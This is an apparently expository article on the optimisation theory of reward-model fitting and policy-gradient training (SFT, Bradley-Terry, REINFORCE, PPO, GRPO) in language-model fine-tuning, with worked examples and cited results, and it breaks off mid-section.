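# How reward-model training and policy training behave as optimisation problems in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

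## The training objectives and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. It follows pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network so that its responses do well on some measure of quality, such as whether people prefer them or whether a program finds the final answer to a mathematics problem correct. Both stages work by gradient steps. A training program computes how an objective, which is a single number, would change if each of the network's parameters moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that improves it. The stages differ in their objectives, and some objectives are much easier to improve by small steps than others.

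Given a prompt $x$, the network assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. This distribution, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with parameters $\theta$, is the *policy*. The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses. Developers then need a way to score new responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use a reward model, a second network trained on people's or another AI's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they use an automatic pass-or-fail check. In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model or check scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring ones more probable. Either kind of score is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality the designers want, and this last step does not ensure that the two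 agree.

### Three objectives

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the example responses, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe as training the model to imitate an expert. With $N$ examples, each a prompt $x_k$ and a response $y_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x_k).$$

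A response is a sequence of tokens, so its log-probability is a sum over those tokens, and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of next-token prediction. The set of examples does not depend on the parameters.

The reward model $r_\phi$ has its own parameters $\phi$ and its own loss. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, derive it from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices means minimising

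$$L_{\text{BT}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only differences enter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The data are again fixed. (If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen and has no finite minimum.)

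Policy training maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model. A reward model learns from responses that a particular policy produced. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain the penalty as a way to keep the new policy near the responses on which the reward model's scores are accurate. They argue that a rule-based checker removes this concern, and set $\beta=0$. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also omits the penalty, to encourage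 exploration.

In $J$, the parameters affect the distribution that generates the data, whereas in the two losses they affect only the quantity being averaged. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish two versions of $J$, one using the reward that actually governs people's preferences and one using an estimate of it, and note that developers can check progress only on the second. Any theorem about maximising $J$ therefore applies to the version with the estimated reward.

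### The policy gradient and the algorithms that use it

Take one prompt and leave out the penalty. Expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, and the reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Nobody can carry out that sum, because there are far too many responses. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ by the chain rule, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

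$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

One can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling a response, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so any program can serve as a checker. Applying the same manipulation to the KL term gives $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, so the penalty acts like a deduction from the reward of each response that is more probable under the policy than under the reference.

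The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is also the SFT update for the example $y$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, therefore describe most reinforcement learning on language models as supervised learning on outputs that the model itself generated. Conversely, Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the example response and zero for every other response. The reward is larger when the example response is less likely under the policy, which exactly offsets how rarely the policy would sample it.

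REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic method. It samples responses, scores them, and takes a gradient step. Its gradient estimates are unbiased but noisy. Subtracting a *baseline* $b(x)$ from the reward reduces the noise. The baseline is commonly an estimate of the average reward on that prompt, so responses that score better than usual become more likely and the rest less likely. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient estimate, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*.

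Sampling from a large model takes a lot of compute, so it helps to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, however, those responses come from an outdated policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one and clips that ratio. Once the ratio has left the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ (0.8 to 1.2, say) in the direction that improves the objective, the sample stops contributing to the gradient. If the ratio has moved in the direction that worsens the objective, the sample still contributes in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping or a penalty averaged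 −0.39 because it scored very badly on one task. These were small control problems, but language-model training later adopted the update rule almost unchanged.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, another network of roughly the policy's size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in the original run) and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly in the loss. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train R1-Zero and R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, and GRPO became the usual point of comparison. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) still compares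 its variant with GRPO and reports a gain of 6.0 percentage points in average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO. The first comes from dividing by the length of each response. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. The second comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is 0.33 with one success in eight samples and 0.5 with four in eight, so the harder prompt gets about one and a half times the weight per unit of advantage. Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions, leaving the policy gradient with a group-mean baseline. (The mean includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the expected step by the factor $(G-1)/G$ but does not change its direction.) In their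 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept lengthening responses after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited response length and made incorrect responses much shorter, with similar accuracy.

Dividing by the standard deviation is an error if the goal is expected reward, but Davis and Recht show that with pass-or-fail rewards it amounts to a different goal. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ over prompts. Rejection sampling, which takes an SFT step on the correct samples, maximises approximately $\log p$. GRPO maximises approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, in an idealised version with large groups, no clipping and no division by length. All three functions increase with $p$, so a flexible enough policy has the same best solution under each, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the other two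 to $p$ itself. The paths to that solution can still differ a lot.

### What convergence means

Here $f(\theta)$ is a loss to minimise, with $f=-J$ for policy training. A *global optimum* is a parameter setting that no other setting beats. A *stationary point* is one where the gradient is zero; it may be a global optimum, a poor local minimum, a saddle or part of a plateau. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For a function of one variable with a second derivative, this means the second derivative is never negative. On a convex loss every stationary point is a global minimum. A function is *concave* if its negative is convex, which is the property one wants when maximising. A function is *smooth* with constant $L$ if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so the gradient at one point predicts fairly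 well how the function changes nearby.

A *convergence rate* is how quickly some measure of error shrinks with the number of steps $T$. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its value takes a hundred times as many steps at a rate of $1/T$, and ten thousand times as many at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. What a rate means depends heavily on whether the error is the distance from the best achievable loss or only the size of the gradient.

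For stochastic gradient descent on a smooth loss that need not be convex, the standard result concerns the gradient. The update is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta g_t$, with step size $\eta$ and a noisy gradient estimate $g_t$. Smoothness implies

$$f(\theta_{t+1})\le f(\theta_t)-\eta\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot g_t+\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

Now average over the noise. If $g_t$ is unbiased, the middle term becomes $-\eta\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2$, a guaranteed average decrease. If the variance of $g_t$ is at most $\sigma^2$, the last term is at most $\frac{L\eta^2}{2}(\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2+\sigma^2)$. For $\eta\le 1/L$, adding up $T$ steps gives

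$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(f(\theta_0)-f^*)}{\eta T}+L\eta\sigma^2,$$

where $f^*$ is a lower bound on the loss. The total decrease cannot exceed $f(\theta_0)-f^*$, so the gradient cannot stay large for ever. With a constant step size the noise leaves a floor of $L\eta\sigma^2$. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ the whole bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and since it bounds the *squared* gradient, halving the typical gradient can take sixteen times as many steps.

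The argument used the following:

1. The objective is one fixed function from the first step to the last.
2. The loss has a lower bound (for policy training, the reward has an upper bound).
3. The loss is smooth, with a finite $L$.
4. The gradient estimates are unbiased.
5. Their variance has a finite bound.
6. The step size is at most $1/L$, and small enough for the length of the run.
7. The update is the plain one. Practical optimisers such as Adam instead rescale each parameter's step with running statistics of past gradients.

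SFT on randomly drawn examples meets the conditions on the objective and on bias. REINFORCE also meets them if the reward, the reference and the set of prompts are fixed. The distribution of responses changes as $\theta$ changes, but $J$ is an expectation over that distribution, so it remains one fixed function of $\theta$. The objective becomes *non-stationary* when the reward, the reference or the set of prompts changes. For example, the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses and resets the reference to the current policy, so each round has a new $J$. Bias has separate causes, such as clipping on reused samples and GRPO's division by response length.

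Even where all seven conditions hold, the conclusion is only that the gradient becomes small. To get from there to a good solution requires something more, and the usual candidate is *gradient domination*: for some constant $\mu>0$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\,(f(\theta)-f^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta,$$

with $f^*$ now the best achievable loss. Under this condition a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss, so every stationary point is a global optimum, with or without convexity. Exact gradient descent with $\eta\le1/L$ then multiplies the remaining error by at most $1-\mu\eta$ per step, a geometric rate. If $\mu$ is minute, however, the rate is worth little.

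### One prompt and one logit

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the policy has a single parameter, the logit $z$. The probability of the good answer is $p=\sigma(z)$, and $dp/dz=p(1-p)$.

SFT on the good answer minimises $-\log p$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $z$ is $-(1-p)$, and the second derivative is $p(1-p)$, which is always positive, so the loss is convex in $z$. Expected reward is $p$ itself, with first derivative $p(1-p)$ and second derivative $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. It is convex in $z$ where $p<1/2$ and concave where $p>1/2$, so maximising it is not a concave problem, even with one parameter and a perfect reward.

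At $p=0.001$ the SFT slope is 0.999 and the expected-reward slope is 0.000999, a ratio of a thousand. The wrong answer dominates, and SFT pushes almost as hard as it ever can, while the policy gradient hardly pushes at all. The following slopes include those of the other algorithms, with groups of eight samples and no KL penalty:

| Method | Average slope in $z$ | $p=0.001$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.999$ |
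|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the good answer | $1-p$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| REINFORCE (expected reward) | $p(1-p)$ | 0.000999 | 0.25 | 0.000999 |
| GRPO, idealised large group | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.032 | 0.5 | 0.032 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | average of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, $q$ = share correct | 0.0026 | 0.46 | 0.0026 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 samples | $(1-p)\,(1-(1-p)^8)$ | 0.0080 | 0.498 | 0.001 |

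Rejection sampling has the same objective as SFT, $\log p$, but at $p=0.001$ its average slope is less than a hundredth of SFT's. This is because the slope is multiplied by the chance of sampling at least one correct answer. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains models on $\log p$ from their own samples, gives this chance as $1-(1-p)^N$ for $N$ samples, which is 0.008 for eight samples at $p=0.001$. So the logarithm explains only part of SFT's advantage. The rest comes from a person or another model supplying the correct answer, so that the policy doesn't have to find it by sampling. Davis and Recht point out that in the limiting case, where the base model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one, no version of the policy gradient makes progress.

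The REINFORCE row also shows that a policy can satisfy the standard guarantee and still perform badly. The example meets every condition on the problem: expected reward is smooth with $L$ below 0.1, the reward is bounded, and the one-sample gradient estimate is unbiased with variance $p(1-p)^3$, which never exceeds 0.11. But the slope is the same at $p=0.001$ as at $p=0.999$, so a training run that stopped once the gradient fell below 0.001 could stop with a policy that almost always fails. For SFT, the same threshold would mean a loss of about 0.001. Gradient domination fails for expected reward because the slope equals $p$ times the distance from the optimum, and $p$ has no positive lower bound over all $z$.

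A KL penalty does not change the slope at the start of training. The slope becomes $p(1-p)\,[1-\beta(z-z_0)]$, where $z_0$ is the reference policy's logit. The best $z$ is now finite and equals $z_0+1/\beta$, which is 25 above the start for $\beta=0.04$. Training begins at $z=z_0$, where the bracket equals 1 and the slope is still 0.000999.

The difficulty comes from how parameters map to probabilities. Expected reward is linear in $p$, and subtracting a KL penalty makes it concave, but as a function of the logit, expected reward flattens at both ends. A real network has many layers between its weights and its logits, so the SFT loss is not convex in the weights either. It is still convex in the logits, which gives it a large gradient with respect to them when an example response is improbable, whereas the gradient of expected reward is small there.

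## Theorems on fitting the reward model

Fitting a reward model is the better understood of the two optimisation problems. Its data stay fixed, and for a simple enough reward model it reduces to logistic regression, which statisticians have studied for decades. Suppose the reward is linear, $r_\phi(x,y)=\phi^\top\psi(x,y)$. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers, or *features*, that describes a prompt and a response, and training adjusts only the weights $\phi$. In a language model, $\psi$ could be the activations that feed the last layer, with every earlier layer frozen. For comparison $i$, let $\delta_i=\psi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\psi(x_i,y_{l,i})$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss on $n$ comparisons is then

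$$L_{\text{BT}}(\phi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-\phi^\top\delta_i}\big).$$

This is the loss of a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the feature difference, without an intercept.

### Convexity and identifiability

Let $s_i=\sigma(\phi^\top\delta_i)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{BT}}=-\frac1n\sum_i(1-s_i)\,\delta_i,\qquad \nabla^2L_{\text{BT}}=\frac1n\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top.$$

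Each pair pushes the weights along its own feature difference, with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome. If the model ranks a pair backwards by 7 points, the strength is 0.999. The loss is therefore steep where the model is badly wrong. The SFT loss is also steep there, but expected reward is flat.

For any direction $v$, the curvature $v^\top\nabla^2L_{\text{BT}}\,v$ is the average of $s_i(1-s_i)(v^\top\delta_i)^2$, which is never negative, so the loss is convex. The curvature along $v$ is zero only if $v^\top\delta_i=0$ for every pair. The loss is therefore strictly convex exactly when the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d$ comparisons. Theorists often assume this condition holds. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) require the average of $\delta\delta^\top$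 to exceed a positive constant in every direction, for every language they train on. They also adapt models to a new language with as few as 100 comparisons, which span at most 100 directions. The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 features, so a sample that small can't meet the condition by itself.

Some directions cannot be learned from comparisons, however many the annotators make. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in $\delta_i$, and so does a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. Comparisons therefore identify a reward only up to one additive term per prompt, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*. The extra term does no harm in policy training, because it acts as a baseline.

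Missing links between responses to the same prompt are more serious, because policy training depends on which response scores higher. If every response has its own free score, the Hessian is a weighted Laplacian of the graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges are comparisons. Adding a constant to every score in one connected component then leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if annotators compared A with B and C with D but made no comparisons across the two pairs, the loss is the same whether A scores above or below C. Only shared features can determine this order, by carrying over what the model learned from other prompts.

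A strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser, but the speed of convergence depends on how strongly the loss curves. At a score gap of $g$, the factor $s(1-s)$ equals $1/(2+e^{g}+e^{-g})$. It is at least 0.105 if no gap exceeds 2, but can fall to 0.000045 if gaps can reach 10. If the gaps are bounded and the feature differences span the space, the loss satisfies gradient domination and gradient descent converges geometrically, though the guaranteed rate is very slow when gaps are wide.

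### Deep reward models

Developers usually train all the layers of a reward model, which makes the scores nonlinear in the weights. The loss remains convex in the scores but not in the weights. Its gradient is the average of $-(1-s_i)\nabla_\phi[r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})]$, which can be zero at weights that fit the data poorly, for example where the terms from different pairs cancel.

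The standard guarantee for stochastic gradient descent still applies as long as the weights stay in a bounded region, where the loss is smooth. This guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, so the resulting reward model may be far from the best one. Stronger results exist for extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such theorems may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn features.

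With unlimited comparisons, the true reward is still a global minimum of the loss for any network that can represent it. The loss for each pair equals the entropy of the choice plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, and the divergence is zero when the predictions are right. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and also bound the error of the best fit on a finite sample. For nonlinear rewards, their bound contains a term proportional to the network's curvature that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. They leave removing this term as an open problem. The bound also applies only to the global minimiser, which gradient descent may not find.

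### Separable comparisons and growing scores

Suppose annotators compare two responses four times and the first wins three. At a score gap of $g$, the average loss is $-\tfrac34\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac14\log\sigma(-g)$, with derivative $\sigma(g)-\tfrac34$. The loss is smallest at $g=\log3\approx1.10$, where $\sigma(g)=\tfrac34$. If the first response wins all four, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which keeps falling as $g$ rises, so no finite gap minimises it. The two cases may differ only by chance, because a response whose true gap is $\log3$ wins all four comparisons with probability $0.75^4\approx0.32$.

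When a dataset holds a single label for each pair, every pair has a unanimous result. If some setting of the weights ranks every pair as labelled, the data are *separable*, and multiplying its scores by any constant above 1 lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this case for linear models. The loss has no stationary point at any finite $\phi$, because if the weights $\phi_{\text{s}}$ rank every pair correctly, $\phi_{\text{s}}^\top\nabla L_{\text{BT}}$ is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is never zero. The gradient does tend to zero during training, consistent with the standard guarantee, but only because the weights grow without bound.

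They do so slowly. In the four-out-of-four example, gradient descent from $g=0$ with step size 1 reaches a gap of about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000. In general the weights grow like $\log t$ after $t$ steps, and their direction tends to the *maximum-margin* direction, the one that makes the smallest score gap in the training set as large as possible for weights of a given length. A pair with gap $g$ contributes roughly $e^{-g}$ to the gradient, so once the gaps are large, the pairs with the smallest gaps contribute nearly all of it. (A mislabelled pair that the model has managed to fit is probably among them.)

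Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like $1/t$ while the error in direction typically falls only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand and the directional error by about half. Held-out loss can rise during training even if no rankings change, because any held-out pair that the model ranks wrongly adds more to the loss as the scores grow. These results are for plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam converge to a different direction.

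The scale of a reward model's scores therefore depends partly on when training stopped. This scale affects policy training but not ranking accuracy. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so doubling every score has the same effect on it as halving $\beta$. GRPO removes the scale from the advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

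A penalty on large scores restores a finite minimum. Adding $0.05\,g^2$ to the average loss in the example gives a gap of 1.6 for four wins out of four, but it also shrinks the gap for three out of four from 1.10 to 0.74. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that the optimum is also finite with a KL term whose effect strengthens as the predicted probability approaches 1. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation of the reward model, which is too strong a claim because a finite score gap can still be wrong.

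### Statistical guarantees and policy failure

Even a perfect optimiser has only a finite sample to work with. The 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues bounds the resulting error for a linear reward, on the assumptions that annotators choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that features and weights are bounded. The bounds rule out infinite scores. Let $\hat\phi$ be the *maximum likelihood estimate*, meaning the weights with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, and $\phi^*$ the true weights. With probability at least $1-q$,

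$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big((\hat\phi-\phi^*)^\top\delta_i\big)^2}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/q)}{\gamma^2n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $s(1-s)$ can take. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the training pairs. The proof compares the loss at the two points. The estimate has a loss no higher than the true weights do, and the loss curves upwards, so the estimate can be far from the truth only if the loss has a noticeable slope at the truth. That slope is an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, which makes it of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

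Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Because $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially with the range of scores, this rate is more informative than the bound's numerical value.

A policy trained on this estimate can still be bad. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses and true weights $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
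|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

C is one point better than B but loses their only comparison with probability 0.27. When that happens, the fitted first weight is positive instead of −1, and both responses with the first feature get high scores. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then usually picks A or B, both of which are at least one point worse than D. The average shortfall is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. More data don't help, because every extra comparison is between A and B.

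For any new pair with feature difference $\delta$, the error in the score gap is at most $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ times the root-mean-square error on the training pairs, where $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i\delta_i^\top$. If a direction appears in only one of the $n$ training comparisons, this factor is about $\sqrt n$ for a new pair that differs along that direction. This cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

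Their remedy, *pessimism*, is to subtract a margin of error from each score before choosing. In the example, the scores of A and B fall a lot because they depend on the badly measured first weight. D's score falls little, even though no annotator saw D, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and $n-1$ comparisons measured that difference. The shortfall then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Simulations of this example, with $n$ from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size, agreed with both results. Such margins are hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in policy training as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

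Developers can also choose better comparisons. Han and colleagues study direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall. The choice of pairs affects these bounds only through one matrix, which measures how well the labelled pairs determine each direction in parameter space. Since labels cost much more than responses, they suggest generating many responses and sending annotators only the most informative pairs. Their selection rules needed fewer labels than common ones in synthetic tests and on two public text datasets.

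### Overfitting after one epoch

OpenAI's InstructGPT team reported in 2022 that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons could get worse after a single *epoch*, one pass through the training data. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute this to how the loss function behaves when some responses are rarely compared. Their smallest example has three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third once. Whatever the outcome of that single comparison, the fitted reward gap for the pair is infinite, and with probability 0.27 it has the wrong sign.

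They prove that for any $n$ above 500 there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fully fitted reward exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 is roughly the chance that the third response appears exactly once (0.37) times the chance that it wins (0.27). The result is consistent with the classical theorem that maximum likelihood finds the true reward in the limit, because that theorem keeps the comparison frequencies fixed as $n$ grows, while here the rare comparison gets rarer.

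Stopping early helps because, after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response should have about 460 more wins than losses, and the third has a net count of plus or minus 1, so the first scores higher whichever way the third's single comparison went. This rule is flawed because it favours responses that are compared often. A response that wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons has a net count of 200, while one that wins 90% of 100 has only 80. One epoch on a large dataset also takes thousands of steps rather than one, so the theorem explains the observed overfitting only by analogy.

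After each epoch, the paper's proposed method moves every label part of the way towards the model's own predicted probability. The score gaps for pairs with many comparisons settle near their true values before the labels have moved much, while the labels on rare pairs drift towards one half and their scores stay close to where they started. This method also depends on stopping in time. In the paper's idealised equations, the only resting point has every gap at zero and every label at one half, so a run that continued forever could settle only on a reward model with no preferences.

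To test it, they trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, labelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while held-out loss under the new method kept falling until it levelled off. The models are small by current standards, and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction.

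### Label noise

Some noise in preference labels is useful, because the size of a reward gap is inferred from how often annotators prefer the response with the lower true reward. If they always preferred the response with the higher true reward, any model able to represent that reward could separate the data, and its scores would grow without limit. Random labelling errors unrelated to the gap do distort the fit. If annotators hit the wrong button 10% of the time, a true gap of 1.10 is fitted as 0.85 and a true gap of 3 as 1.83. The order survives in these two cases, but large gaps shrink more than small ones, so the fitted gaps no longer add up along a chain of comparisons and a single set of scores cannot match them all.

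*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds the gain in true reward that any fitting method can achieve from $M$ comparisons. The paper assumes that every response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so nothing learned about one response carries over to another. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ such draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. In the most favourable case, where every response suits every prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most $\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$ standard deviations, which is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. This upper bound is the same with noiseless labels and with Bradley-Terry noise, though noise lowers the constant in the gain that the paper proves is achievable.

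They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the gains well, with or without Bradley-Terry noise in the labels. This is reassuring about random noise, but it doesn't show what happens when annotators err in the same direction.

Real annotators may well do that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that preference labels depend on instructions, culture and time pressure, and warns that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) raises a similar concern about role-playing dialogue, where quality is partly a matter of taste and a Bradley-Terry model can overfit the noise. More labels from the same people reduce random error, but the estimate then converges on their systematic preferences.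 If 60% of annotators favour one response and 40% the other, the fitted reward gap approaches 0.41, which represents a mild preference that perhaps none of them holds.

### The distribution behind the comparisons

The positive results in this section all concern pairs like those in the training set, and a reward model can do well on such pairs while having learned the wrong thing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset, exploits surface cues. Within that dataset the cues predict which response annotators chose, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not discourage the model from using them, and more comparisons from the same source would only reinforce them. The paper proposes estimating how each training pair affects the loss on a separate benchmark, reweighting the pairs accordingly and retraining, which changes the training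 distribution.

Policy training also changes the factor $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. As the policy improves on its proxy reward, it produces responses unlike those that annotators compared, and the original comparisons put no upper bound on the factor for pairs of these new responses.

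## Theorems on policy training with exact gradients

Policy training takes the fitted reward as given and searches for a policy that scores well on it. The classical theorems about this search assume *exact gradients*, meaning that each update averages over all possible responses instead of a sample. This removes sampling noise and isolates the effect of the objective's shape. The theorems also assume a *tabular softmax* policy, in which each response $y$ to a prompt has its own logit $\theta_y$, and $\pi(y)=e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Under these assumptions, gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to the highest possible expected reward, though it may take an extremely long time.

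### Gradient domination

Suppose that training could adjust the probabilities directly. For one prompt, expected reward is $V(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$, which is linear in the probabilities. The shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ is

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)=\sum_y\big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big)\,r(y),$$

and this is exactly the slope of $V$ in the direction from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. If no direction that keeps the probabilities valid has much slope, the shortfall must be small. This is a form of gradient domination, and it rules out bad stationary points.

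*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for sequences of decisions. In text generation, each decision is the choice of the next token, and the *state* is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The paper's bound on the shortfall multiplies the slope by a *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which compares how often the best policy visits each state with how often the current policy does. If the best response begins with a phrase that the current policy produces once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million, so the shortfall can be large even when the slope is tiny.

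Real policies adjust logits, and the chain rule then adds a factor:

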